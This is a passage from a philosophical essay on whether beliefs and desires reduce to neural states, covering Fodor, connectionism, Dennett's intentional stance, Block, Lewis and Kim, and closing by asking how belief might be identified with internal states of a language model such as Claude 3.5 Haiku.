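Fodor then argues that this disjunction is not a natural kind of physics. He uses "natural kind" of a science to mean, roughly, a class that the science has laws about. Events in which something is moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, for example, are not a natural kind, because no science has a law about them as a class. He thinks physics is extremely unlikely to have a law about the class of events that are wampum-swapping, bill-passing or cheque-signing.

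A reductionist could try to build the missing law. Suppose each physical way of exchanging money ($P_1$, $P_2$, and so on) leads, by a law of physics, to a corresponding physical outcome ($P_1^*$, $P_2^*$, and so on) that counts as an instance of $S_2$. It follows logically that "$P_1$ or $P_2$ or …" brings about "$P_1^*$ or $P_2^*$ or …", which looks like a physical version of the economic law. Fodor replies that joining laws with "or" does not always produce a law. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat. He does not think it is a law that sunlight on green plants or friction causes carbohydrate production or heat, although the statement is true.

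This is the most contestable step. Fodor explains kinds by laws and laws by kinds, and he admits that he can't avoid this circularity. He also says that someone could insist that the combined statement is a law, but they would then need another account of what a kind is. Jaegwon Kim later used the step to argue against Fodor, saying that if such a mixed disjunction is not a proper kind, neither is the mental state that it matches.

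Fodor's picture has the advantage of explaining why psychological laws have exceptions. If exceptionless bridge laws tied psychology to exceptionless laws of physics, psychological laws would have no exceptions either. But suppose it is a rough law that people who expect rain and want to stay dry take an umbrella. The woman at the window might still get a cramp in her hand and leave without hers. On Fodor's account, her physical state that morning would be one of the many that can implement this belief and desire, but no physical law would lead from it to a state that counts as taking an umbrella. Physiology explains the lapse, and psychologists have no reason to care about it. They could remove such exceptions by recognising a separate psychological kind for every physical variant, but then they would have no generalisations left to state.

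### What follows for neuroscience

Fodor's conclusion about psychology depends on the difference between particular events and kinds of event. *Token physicalism* is the claim that every particular event the sciences describe is a physical event. Fodor accepts it, so he thinks the woman's thought about rain was an event in her brain. *Type physicalism* is the stronger claim that every property mentioned in a scientific law is a physical property. Fodor rejects this claim, which would require all thoughts that it is about to rain to have something physical in common. He suspects that many physiological psychologists believed in reduction only because they confused the two claims.

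Fodor gives two reasons for thinking that psychological kinds are not neural kinds. The first is that in 1974 there was no firm evidence of more than a crude match between them, and the neuropsychologist Karl Lashley had held that a nervous system can reach the same psychological end by many different means. The second is that if a computer, which has no neurons, could have psychological states, there could be no law that a given psychological state occurs only where a given neural state does. Fodor remarks that nobody intended the unity of science to be refuted by early artificial intelligence programs such as those of Newell, Shaw and Simon.

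Fodor thinks we would still need psychology even if we could easily observe brains, because neuroscience does not contain the categories that psychological laws are about. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, complains that Fodor wavers between treating this independence as a claim about what we can know and treating it as a claim about what there is. In 1974, at least, Fodor says that special sciences exist because of how the world is put together, not because of our limited access to it.

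Fodor's argument gives a defender of beliefs a reply to Churchland's complaint that folk psychology is isolated. Economics is isolated from physics in the same way, and nobody concludes that money doesn't exist. But the argument assumes that the higher-level science has true generalisations. If Churchland is right that folk psychology is a false theory, it has none to protect, and an alchemist could defend alchemy with Fodor's argument as easily as with the functionalist's. The argument gives a reason to doubt that psychology will reduce to neuroscience, but no reason to think that folk psychology is true.

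Even if psychology is independent of its implementation, it doesn't follow that psychologists can ignore the brain. Fodor thinks the main purpose of reduction is to explain the physical mechanisms by which events fit the laws of a higher-level science. Neuroscientists can study those mechanisms, even if their explanation of how one creature reaches a decision doesn't apply to another.

### A dilemma for networks

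Fodor later used the distinction between psychology and its implementation against connectionism. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), he and Pylyshyn agree with the connectionists that the mind contains states that represent the world, but disagree with them over whether those representations have parts, as sentences do. Fodor and Pylyshyn believe that we think in a "language of thought", an inner system of symbols that combine by rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* presents the idea as a theory of the propositional attitudes. On this theory, believing that it is raining and hoping that it is raining are different psychological relations to an inner sentence with that meaning.

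Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument is that thought is *systematic*, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. You don't meet people who can understand "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". You might if people learned languages from a phrase book, since a tourist can memorise one phrase without the other. But speakers learn words and ways of combining them, so anyone who has the parts of the first sentence also has the parts of the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that thoughts must have parts for the same reason. They expect animal thought to be systematic too. It would be very odd to find an animal that could learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle, but could never learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

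A modeller could make a network represent the thought that John loves the girl by switching on three units, one for John as the lover, one for loving and one for the girl as the person loved. The unit for John as the lover is then no more related to a unit for John as the person loved than to a unit for having a handle. Someone could therefore build a network that can represent the thought that John loves the girl but not the thought that the girl loves John, and nothing in connectionist theory explains why human minds are never like that.

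Connectionists could respond by building or training a network whose states do have parts that combine by rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn agree that this is possible, but say such a network would only show how a brain might *implement* a language of thought. They compare it with the VAX, a computer of the time, whose circuits are a network of elements that pass on excitation and switch at thresholds, but which handles representations as an ordinary computer working on symbols. *Systematicity redux* states the resulting dilemma, that a connectionist theory is inadequate if it can't explain systematicity, and is not an alternative to a language of thought if it explains systematicity by implementing one.

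According to *Connectionism and the language of thought*, some connectionists denied that thought is as systematic as Fodor and Pylyshyn claim. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had never rejected structured representations and had made many attempts to build them into networks. If so, structure can't be the main point of disagreement. The objection is historically fair, but it leaves open whether a network with structured representations would rival the language of thought or be an instance of it.

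### Smolensky's coffee

Paul Smolensky tried to avoid both sides of the dilemma. He held that the exact laws of a connectionist mind describe its units, and that symbols and rules describe it only approximately. He compared the two levels of description to quantum and classical mechanics. A computer running a program does exactly what the program specifies, unless it breaks down. A network that only roughly follows symbolic rules is therefore not implementing them in the same sense, although the rules may predict most of what it does.

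In his example, a network's representation of coffee is the difference between its representation of a can with coffee and its representation of a can without coffee. Making the same comparison for a man with and without coffee, or a tree with and without coffee, gives different results, because coffee has different features in a can, in someone's hand and on a tree. The three results share a family resemblance, but no single symbol for coffee appears in all of them.

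Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with an inference. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This is valid because "slower than" means the same thing in each statement. If the meanings were merely similar, we would need to know what sort of similarity is enough. Both relations being transitive isn't enough, because "furrier than" is transitive too. We could then infer that turtles are slower than Ferraris from the premises that turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris.

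The reply sets a stricter standard than a psychologist needs. A psychologist has to explain why people reliably draw the right conclusion about turtles, and nearly identical meanings might be enough for that. Smolensky still needed to say how similar the meanings must be, and Fodor and Pylyshyn complained that nobody had. If his view is right, explaining an action by beliefs may be like predicting a ball's path with Newton's laws, which work very well for most purposes but are slightly wrong about what is going on.

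### Working out the rules of chess

Both sides of the dispute so far have assumed that it matters a great deal whether a network rivals a psychological theory or implements it. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, think it matters less, because "autonomy" covers two different claims. Psychology has *ontological* autonomy if its kinds are not identical with neural kinds, and *methodological* autonomy if psychologists can and must study the mind without studying the brain. They accept that multiple realisability supports ontological autonomy, given Fodor's premise about disjunctions, but deny that it supports methodological autonomy.

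Their example is chess, which people can play with wooden pieces, on a screen, or with coconuts in the sand. A piece is a pawn because of where it starts and how it may move, not because of any physical property. If you already know the rules, you can't learn anything about strategy from the physical details of a set. But suppose you have never seen chess and have to work out the rules by watching people play. You notice that the pieces in the front row all have the same size and shape, and you guess, correctly, that they all move in the same way. This clue is useful even though you might not have had it if the game were played with coconuts. McGrath and Russin think cognitive scientists are in the position of the person watching, because they have to work out the rules of the mind and the brain is part of their evidence.

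McGrath and Russin draw the same conclusion about neural networks. Researchers can reconstruct the grammatical structure of sentences from the internal states of language models, and these structures seem to play a causal part in the models' grammatical behaviour. If the models do implement the kind of structure that linguists have long described, that would count against eliminating it from linguistics. But McGrath and Russin add that "not all implementation is 'mere'": linguists could still study the models to learn which grammatical operations they use, or whether a learner needs any built-in bias to acquire them.

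The Dallas example illustrates this on a small scale. The model could have memorised "Austin" as the word that goes with "Dallas" and "capital", or it could have identified the state first. Both hypotheses are psychological and predict the same answer, but the patterns for Texas inside the model are evidence for the second.

McGrath and Russin also accuse Fodor and Pylyshyn of using "implementation" in two senses. The strict sense requires a full specification of the thing implemented, as you have with chess, and then there is nothing left to discover. Cognitive scientists usually use the word more loosely. They talk of implementing "executive function", for example, when nobody has specified exactly what it is. McGrath and Russin think that Fodor and Pylyshyn use the loose sense to classify networks as implementations, and then the strict sense to dismiss them as uninformative.

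## The case that beliefs and desires are patterns in a whole agent

Fodor and Paul Churchland disagree about whether beliefs exist, but both assume that any beliefs would be states inside the head that a good enough science would find. Dennett rejects this assumption. In his view, a person has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what she does by treating her as having them, and this can be true however her brain works.

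### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, you work out what the thing is made of and apply the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, you assume that the thing works as its designer intended. You can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. That prediction fails if someone has filled the clock with liquid helium, and you then have to return to the physical stance.

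When you take the intentional stance toward something, you treat it as a rational agent. (Philosophers call a state "intentional" if it is about something, whether or not it involves acting on purpose.) You work out what the agent ought to believe, given what it has been in a position to learn, and what it ought to want, given its needs. Then you predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. For example, the woman at the window can see the clouds, so she probably expects rain. People generally want to stay dry, so you predict that she will take her umbrella.

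Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in quantity by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires is a believer in the full sense. He excludes a lectern. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will stay put, but we already knew that it wouldn't move and chose its beliefs to fit. He admits the thermostat as a minimal case, with perhaps half a dozen beliefs. These beliefs are hardly about rooms, since the same device with different attachments could control the water level in a tank. If engineers gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would suit fewer other purposes, and its states would be more definitely about heat and this room. Dennett sees no point between the thermostat and us at which real belief begins.

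The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder problem. Suppose Martians could predict everything we do from physics alone, as engineers can predict what a thermostat will do. It would then seem that we are believers only from the point of view of creatures who can't do the physics.

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. In his example, they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict every movement of his fingers as he dials and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the same order with indefinitely many other movements, or another broker could have placed it, and the market would have gone on in the same way. Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern. They could calculate what would have happened in each of those other cases, but to notice what the cases had in common, they would need a category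 such as "ordering 500 shares", and we apply that category by considering what people believe and want.

### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gives a more exact test, based on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness. A series is random if no description of it is shorter than a full listing. So data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a full listing, even if nobody ever finds that description.

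His example is a rectangle of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. A computer prints each row as ten black dots, ten white dots and so on, which makes five black bars, and then changes some dots at random. Storing the result dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the computer has changed only 1% of the dots, we can instead store the rule and list the nine exceptions. If we number the dots from 1 to 900, each exception takes ten bits, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. That makes 90 bits, and even if the rule takes another 100, the total is 190 instead of 900.

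With 10% of the dots changed, listing the exceptions by number would take 900 bits and save nothing. But there are more efficient codes. If a share $p$ of the dots breaks the rule, the best code needs on average about $900 \times H(p)$ bits to record which ones they are, where

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Dots changed | Bits to list each exception by number | Bits with the best code |
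|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 2,250 | 730 |
| 33% | 2,970 | 823 |
| 50% | 4,500 | 900 |

These figures don't include the bits needed to state the rule itself. At 33% noise, the rule must take fewer than 77 bits for the description to save any. At 50%, no saving is possible, and Dennett concludes that the pattern is no longer there, even though the same program printed the dots.

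Dennett thinks that folk psychology describes a noisy pattern. To show how much computation such a description can save, he uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on comes on or stays on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. Some groups of five cells, called gliders, seem to travel across the grid, although no cell moves. In principle, one could build a computer out of gliders and similar shapes, on a grid of about $10^{13}$ cells, and have it play chess. An observer who realised this could predict what the grid would do next by looking for a good chess move, without updating trillions of cells. The prediction could be wrong if the program played badly or stray cells wrecked the machine.

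### A queen that comes out early

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program say of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually expect to chase that queen around the board. Yet none of the program's many explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". If the designer was right, a system can have an attitude, such as a belief, without containing an explicit representation with the same content.

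In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) quotes this story and suggests two ways a program might come to play like that. It might consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other move scores well enough. If the scoring favours aggressive moves, which are hard to make in the opening, the program will keep turning to the queen too soon. Or it might have poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. In that case, Cummins says, bringing out the queen is the opponent's goal. He accepts that descriptions like the designer's are useful, but denies that the program believes anything about when to move its queen, because a belief has to be available as a premise in reasoning and open to revision in the light of evidence.

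Dennett could accept much of this. A person who thought she should get her queen out early could tell you why, and might change her mind after losing ten games. The program would keep getting its queen out early however often it lost, so the designer's remark lets us predict how it opens but not how it responds to losing. A better case for Dennett is Drayson's example of a person who has never considered whether oranges are green. Like the program, she presumably has no stored sentence on the subject, but she can use the belief that oranges aren't green when she needs it, and she would give it up if she came across a green one.

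### Explaining an action by making it reasonable

Hornsby and the philosopher John McDowell also hold that explanations by belief and desire are independent of explanations by neurons, but they argue from rationality rather than prediction. In "Functionalism and Anomalous Monism" (1985), McDowell contrasts two ways of making an event intelligible: showing that it is roughly as it rationally ought to be, and showing that it is an instance of how things generally happen. An account of the woman's motor cortex does the second. Even a complete account would not explain why taking an umbrella made sense to her, so on this view it can't compete with an explanation that does.

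An example in Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1978) shows how easily people can confuse the question of what a state consists in with the question of what goes on inside the system behind it. A man thinks his bank statement records the movement of notes between labelled boxes in a vault. When he learns that he is overdrawn, he explains it with a theory of anti-dollars and vacuums. He needs to learn that being overdrawn consists in having taken out more than he had. The true account of what goes on inside the bank answers a different question.

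Reasons may still be causes. Hornsby thinks that mental causation is real but apparent only at the personal level. She has good reason to keep it because, as Donald Davidson pointed out in 1963, a person can have a reason for doing something and yet do it for a different reason. Showing that the action was reasonable doesn't tell us which reason the person acted on. Egan adds in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that ordinary speech supports treating reasons as causes. In "She quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health", "because" seems to have the same role as in a sentence about an overloaded electrical system starting a fire.

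### An answer to eliminativism

The argument by Ramsey, Stich and Garon works only if common sense requires each belief to have its own separate part or state of the underlying machinery. Dennett and Egan both deny that it does, though they disagree about what beliefs are. For Dennett, to ascribe a belief is to measure, indirectly, a whole set of dispositions spread through the brain and body. Other philosophers, such as Eric Schwitzgebel, identify beliefs with dispositions outright. On his view, to believe something is, roughly, to be disposed to act, think and feel in the ways we associate with believing it. Egan grants that common sense treats beliefs as functionally discrete inner causes, more or less as Ramsey and colleagues claim. But she argues that common sense includes no view about how the brain implements them, so whatever implements them need not be discrete as well.

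Her evidence is that children can competently explain people by their beliefs and desires by the age of six or seven, and nothing suggests that they have opinions about cognitive architecture. Adults largely agree about who believes what, even though some think beliefs are brain states and others think they belong to a soul. In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan poses a dilemma for anyone who disagrees. If common sense requires only that something or other implements beliefs, connectionism can't refute it. If it requires more, such as inner symbols with a grammar, the eliminativist has to show that ordinary people are committed to that, and Bogdan finds the evidence very poor. He describes his own spontaneous thinking as a mess of half-formed associations, and says that if introspection were the test, "connectionism would win hands down".

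Dennett even shares Churchland's picture of what happens in the brain. Both think that beliefs look like sentences mainly because we express them in words, which are more sharply separated than whatever lies behind them. But Churchland expects neuroscientists to find a much better pattern than folk psychology. Dennett replies that a more detailed description will always predict more, but may take so much calculation that nobody would want it. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics for the same reason. He is willing to bet against Churchland. His argument is a strong reply to the prediction that people will stop talking about beliefs, but a weaker one to the claim that folk psychology is false, since a false theory can also be convenient.

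The harder test comes when we ask which of two beliefs or desires moved someone, as with Clouseau's two grounds for suspecting the butler and Alice's two reasons for going to the office. Egan allows that one of Alice's desires can be the cause. She thinks it can be a separate cause in folk psychology without being a separate item in the lower-level theory, and compares it to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, whose chemical structure she expects to have no special significance for biochemists. The comparison is poor because the mutation changes a single letter of DNA at a known place, and biochemists understand well what it does to haemoglobin. Her general point may still be right, but to support it she would need a case in which two causes share the same parts and only one acts.

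Dennett can look for the difference in the wider pattern of what Alice does. Suppose somebody tells her on the way that the e-mail is down. If she walks on without hesitating, she was probably going to see her assistant. If she was going for the e-mail, she might stop, remember the assistant, and then walk on. Stich thought asking what she would have done couldn't settle the matter because she reaches the office either way, but the hesitation is part of the pattern too. If no such difference would ever appear, Dennett has to say there is no fact about which desire moved her. He already says this about some people who deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, but it is much less plausible for an ordinary trip to the office, where most of us would think it mattered what was going through her mind as she set out. Common sense therefore seems neutral about how the brain stores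 beliefs, but not entirely neutral about what happens when somebody acts on one.

### Block's table

The philosopher Ned Block argued in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) that behaving intelligently isn't enough to make something intelligent. He imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour and storing the list in a machine. When you type a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. When you answer, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. For an hour it would converse as well as a person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that all the intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

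Nobody could build this machine. If there were only 1,000 sensible things to say at each of twenty turns, the list would contain $1{,}000^{20} = 10^{60}$ conversations, or about ten billion for every atom in the Earth. Dennett notes that brains are finite, compact and fast, yet can go on learning new words and theories almost without limit. He infers that they must represent things very efficiently. So in any creature we might actually meet, the right behaviour is excellent evidence of the right sort of internal structure.

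But Block's machine needs only to be possible in principle, because Dennett claims that being a believer consists entirely in being predictable from the intentional stance. He can therefore accept that the imaginary machine has beliefs, or he can add a condition about what produces the behaviour. Egan adds such a condition, requiring behaviour to come from inner states with the causal roles that folk psychology gives to beliefs. She describes a robot that behaves exactly like a person because Martian scientists are moving its limbs by remote control. We could predict the robot from the intentional stance, but it might have no beliefs of its own. Block's machine also seems to fail Egan's requirement, because finding a line in a list isn't inferring anything. Dennett would lose little by adopting a condition like hers, since folk psychology would still be compatible with almost any theory of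 the brain.

### Useful fictions and rival interpretations

Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which some critics take to mean that he thinks beliefs are only useful fictions. He replies that some abstract objects are worth taking seriously and others aren't. His "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, is well defined but useless. Beliefs are different because we can test their effects. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw more people in New York than in Tokyo, and its colour or lettering will matter less than what passers-by take it to mean. Dennett counts this as finding a cause, and says philosophers who disagree have taken their idea of causation from a few examples in physics and chemistry.

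The link between short descriptions and reality is more doubtful. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the way data scientists work undermines it, and Martínez and a co-author have proposed a different formal test in the same tradition. One difficulty is that unpacking a compressed file restores the original, but nobody could recover the woman's muscle movements from her belief about rain and her wish to stay dry. Dennett allows for descriptions that leave out the noise, but people may disagree about what counts as noise.

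Dennett accepts that, on his view, there may be no deeper fact about which of two rival accounts gives a person's real beliefs. Suppose that Brown and Jones each have an account of what Ella believes and wants. The accounts agree on most things, but Brown's implies that she will kill herself and Jones's implies that she won't. Both men make some wrong predictions, which they attribute to noise, and over the years they do equally well. Davidson had compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two ways of stating the same temperature. Dennett thinks this understates the difference, because Brown and Jones expect different things to happen.

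If Ella does kill herself, Dennett counts this as one miss for Jones, like Brown's miss about whether she would order the steak or the lobster, though it is natural to conclude that Brown was right about her. He also thinks such ties would be very rare, because interpreting a person is like breaking a cipher, where a longer text leaves less chance of two unrelated solutions. Some interpretations are wrong, such as one that can explain the shooting only by supposing that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates.

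Dennett agrees that the state of Ella's brain just before she died would have favoured Brown, but says that anyone who consults it has left the intentional stance. A critic can reasonably ask why leaving it should matter. If neuroscientists found that a particular state had been pushing her towards the decision for weeks, most people would say that Brown had been right all along. Dennett never ruled out such states, and in 1981 he expected some loose version of the language of thought to prove correct. He insisted only that finding a pattern in what people do and finding a matching pattern in the brain that produces it are separate discoveries.

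## The case for reducing mental states to neural states one species at a time

Putnam used the octopus to argue that hunger is not a brain state. The philosopher David Lewis agreed that octopuses and dogs may be in different physical states when they are hungry, but he kept a restricted identity theory, in which hunger could be one brain state in dogs and another in octopuses. If he is right, neuroscientists who discover what goes on in a hungry dog's brain have found the hunger itself, rather than a rival to it or something that merely implements it.

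### Lewis's argument

Lewis illustrated the argument in *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966) with a combination lock for a bicycle chain. You can know what being unlocked is without knowing how the lock works. Setting the combination usually puts the lock into that state, and a gentle pull then opens it. Someone who takes the lock apart finds a row of slotted discs. Setting the combination lines up the slots, which allows a gentle pull to open the lock. So in these locks, being unlocked is having the slots lined up.

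Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, gives the same argument for minds in three lines:

- Mental state $M$ is the occupant of causal role $R$ (by the definition of $M$).
- Neural state $N$ is the occupant of causal role $R$ (by physiology).
- Therefore, $M$ is $N$.

A causal role is a pattern of typical causes and effects. The belief that it is about to rain, for example, typically results from seeing dark clouds or hearing a forecast, and leads people who want to stay dry to take an umbrella.

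Other identity theorists had treated the last line as a choice that scientists make to keep their theories simple. Lewis thought it follows without any such choice. Suppose a detective tells a long story about how X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. His listeners know nothing about X except what they learn from the story. If they then discover that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of nobody else, they have learned that X is Plum and don't have to decide whether to identify the two.

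For mental states, folk psychology takes the place of the detective's story. Lewis proposes collecting the platitudes that everyone knows about how mental states arise from perception, lead to one another and produce behaviour. Each mental term then names whatever state fills the role that the platitudes describe. Most of the platitudes must be true, but not all. Because they define the terms together, "belief", "desire" and "pain" all name nothing if no set of states comes close to fitting. Lewis therefore accepts that Churchland could be right, although by 1994 he was confident that some states fit well enough.

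The second premise depends on physiology that nobody has yet worked out. In 1966 Lewis supported it by arguing that physics can explain every physical event, so nothing non-physical could have the bodily effects that help to define an experience. *Problems with Lewis' argument for the identity theory* (2012) objects that Lewis defends a weaker version of this claim than the one he uses. The claim that we never need a non-physical cause to explain a movement is certainly weaker than the claim that there are no such causes. This difference matters to dualists, but it doesn't affect the dispute between Lewis and Fodor, who agree that any particular human thought is an event in the brain.

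### Martians and madmen

In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), Lewis imagined a Martian whose pain has the same causes and effects as ours but a very different physical basis. Alward's "Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain" (2004) describes the Martian's pain as the inflation of cavities in its feet, and ours as the activation of certain nerve fibres called C-fibres (a placeholder for whatever the human state turns out to be). If pain everywhere were C-fibre activation, the Martian would feel none. Lewis avoids this result by identifying pain with a physical state only within a given population. He had already made the point against Putnam in 1969 with the example of a lottery, where the winning number can change from week to week but is always identical with some number.

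In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis (1994) writes the identity as "$M$-in-$K$ = $P$", where $K$ is a kind of creature in which the physical state $P$ occupies the role of the mental state $M$. This is still an identity between types, because many people can be in state $P$ at many different times. So even if $M$ is a different physical state in octopuses than in humans, we have no reason to retreat to token physicalism.

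Lewis also wanted to allow for a human whose pain has unusual causes and effects. His madman responds to pain by thinking about mathematics and snapping his fingers, and has no wish to make it stop. Lewis says he is in pain because he is in the state that plays the role of pain in most people.

On Lewis's theory, if enough ordinary people died, leaving mostly people wired like the madman, the madman's state might no longer count as pain, though nothing inside him had changed. This odd consequence gives *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) its title. *Is Lewis's Mixed Theory Mixed Up?* (2012) accepts that philosophers widely deride the theory but defends it, partly because it can explain why it is sometimes indeterminate whether something is in pain. That may be an advantage for borderline cases, but most people will still find it hard to believe that other people's deaths could end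 someone's pain.

A human and a Martian in pain also seem to have something in common. Lewis agrees that they share the property of being in whatever state has the pain role for one's own kind, but he denies that this property causes anything, because it is too much of a mixture. If somebody fries meat in Footscray, for example, it would be absurd to add that the meat cooked because it had the property of being either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora.

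### Jade and pain

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, uses a similar argument against Fodor. People once took jade to be a single mineral, but the word covers two, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose we have examined millions of pieces of jade and found all of them green, and then learn that every piece was jadeite. We have excellent evidence that jadeite is green, but none about the color of nephrite. "Jade is green" therefore combines two claims, one well supported and the other untested, so jade is not a projectable kind.

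Kim doesn't object to every category that can be described using "or". Every emerald is either African or non-African, but emeralds are alike in the ways that matter, so a green one from Africa is evidence that the others are green too.

Kim then asks whether confirming a possible psychological law in humans, that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety, would give us reason to expect it in Martians. He and most of his opponents agree that the law holds in humans because of how human brains are wired. Martians have different wiring, so he concludes that the human evidence doesn't support the law for Martians, just as evidence from jadeite doesn't support claims about nephrite.

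Kim supports the analogy with two principles. The first is that sciences sort things into kinds by their causal powers. The second is that a particular pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realises it, since otherwise new powers would appear at the higher level as if by magic. It follows that if the states that realise pain in different species have different causal powers, they belong to different scientific kinds, and there can be no science of pain in general. If they have the same causal powers, they belong to one kind, and multiple realisation no longer prevents us from identifying pain with it. Kim concentrates on the first case because his opponents believe the powers differ, but the second conclusion follows from the same principles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* similarly describes him as offering a choice between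 denying that mental types are genuine properties that make a causal difference and identifying them with physical types.

Kim would keep a separate psychology for each species and reduce each to that species' neuroscience. He suspects that most reductions in science are local like this. Temperature seems to be an example. The equation that links it to the kinetic energy of molecules can't apply to a vacuum filled with radiation, which has a temperature but no molecules.

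Derk Pereboom and Hilary Kornblith object that reducing pain separately in each species is a form of eliminativism, since it leaves the pains of different species with nothing in common. Kim replies that they share a pattern of causes and effects, which is all a functionalist should expect them to share. He admits that "pain" in general may express a concept that matches no single property in the world. But the same is true of "table", and tables exist, unlike phlogiston, even though no science has laws about tables as such. By the same reasoning, human beliefs are real and a science of them is possible, but there may be no science covering every possible believer.

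### What Fodor and Sober save

Fodor answered Kim in "Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years" (1997). He accepted that jade is not projectable but denied that pain is like jade. To be jade is to be one of two minerals, so nothing else could count, whereas for a functionalist, to be in pain is to be in some state with the right role, and there is no fixed list of the states that qualify. Kim had argued that being in a state with that role is the same property as being in one or another of the states that qualify, which Fodor said functionalists deny. Kim had already said that an open-ended list would make no difference, so neither gives the other much reason to change his view on this point.

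Fodor's better point is that we find out whether a category is projectable by trying to generalise about it, and that we can't rule it out just because its members are made of different things. Geologists generalise about mountains, for example, even though mountains are made of many materials. Fodor admitted that he couldn't explain why such different materials so often produce the same large-scale regularities.

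Kim can fairly ask for an explanation, because evidence from humans supports a prediction about Martians only if something makes the two alike in the relevant way. Natural selection, for instance, might make them alike by favouring any creature that becomes cautious after an injury, whatever its nerves are like. But if we expect caution only because we wouldn't call a state "pain" unless it led to caution, the law is true by definition and gives us no new information about Martians.

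Elliott Sober's "The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism" (1999) argues against an assumption behind Fodor's original argument, that a list of very different physical states joined by "or" can't serve as a law or an explanation. Sober holds that an explanation containing such a list is still an explanation. For example, dough rises if yeast ferments the sugar in it or if baking soda reacts with an acid. A cook who understands the chemistry of both knows why her bread and her scones rise. It would be strange to say she has no explanation until she replaces her two accounts with the single statement that raising agents make dough rise. Sober grants that a higher-level explanation may unify more cases, while a physical one goes deeper, but he sees no objective reason to prefer unity to depth.

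If Sober is right, multiple realisation doesn't prevent reduction even across species, and Lewis and Kim didn't need to restrict it to one species at a time. Fodor can still say that higher-level explanations are true and cover more cases, but not that the variety of physical states rules out a physical explanation of the same events. Kim's point that evidence about one physical realisation doesn't automatically extend to another also survives, just as testing only yeast gives a cook no reason to trust baking soda.

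### Beliefs as a map

Pain is a convenient example because we can easily imagine a single neural state for it in each species. People might believe any of an unlimited number of propositions, so it would be much harder to find a separate neural state to identify with each belief. Lewis suggested in 1972 that belief is a single state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature relates objects to numbers.

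Lewis later compared a person's beliefs to a map. If a map of Melbourne shows that the suburb of Collingwood is east of Fitzroy, no piece of it shows only that fact, because any piece large enough to show it also shows something about the suburbs' size and shape. If the brain represents the world this way, Lewis thinks we have beliefs the way we have the blues, which don't divide into separate items, and a single belief is not the sort of thing that can occupy a causal role.

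Lewis holds that folk psychology leaves open whether mental representation is like a map or like a set of sentences, so he rejects Ramsey, Stich and Garon's claim that common sense requires functionally discrete beliefs. But if mental representation is like a map, his reduction identifies a whole system of beliefs with a whole system of neural states, and doesn't show which of Clouseau's two beliefs led him to suspect the butler.

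### Belief in one trained network

To apply Lewis's argument to a language model, researchers would specify the causal role of the belief that Dallas is in Texas and find out what, if anything, occupies that role in the model. They would then identify the belief, in that model, with a type of activation or weight state. The patterns that Lindsey and colleagues associate with Texas are candidates for a passing thought in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A weight state that occupied the role of a lasting belief might also store much else.

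Such an identity might hold for only one model. Kim considers the same worry about people, whose brains differ from one another and change with age and injury. He replies that even if very few people shared a physical structure, each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's own neurobiology, though research into that structure might not be worth the trouble. He thinks a science of human psychology is possible only because humans happen to be alike enough.

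One model is a broader subject than one person, though. Kim remarks that people are probably less alike than cars of the same Chevrolet model. Exact copies of a language model are more alike than any two cars, because they have the same weights. If researchers established an identity in one copy, it would hold in all of them and could help explain the model's answers about Texas in millions of conversations. But it would not explain why models with different weights give the same answers.

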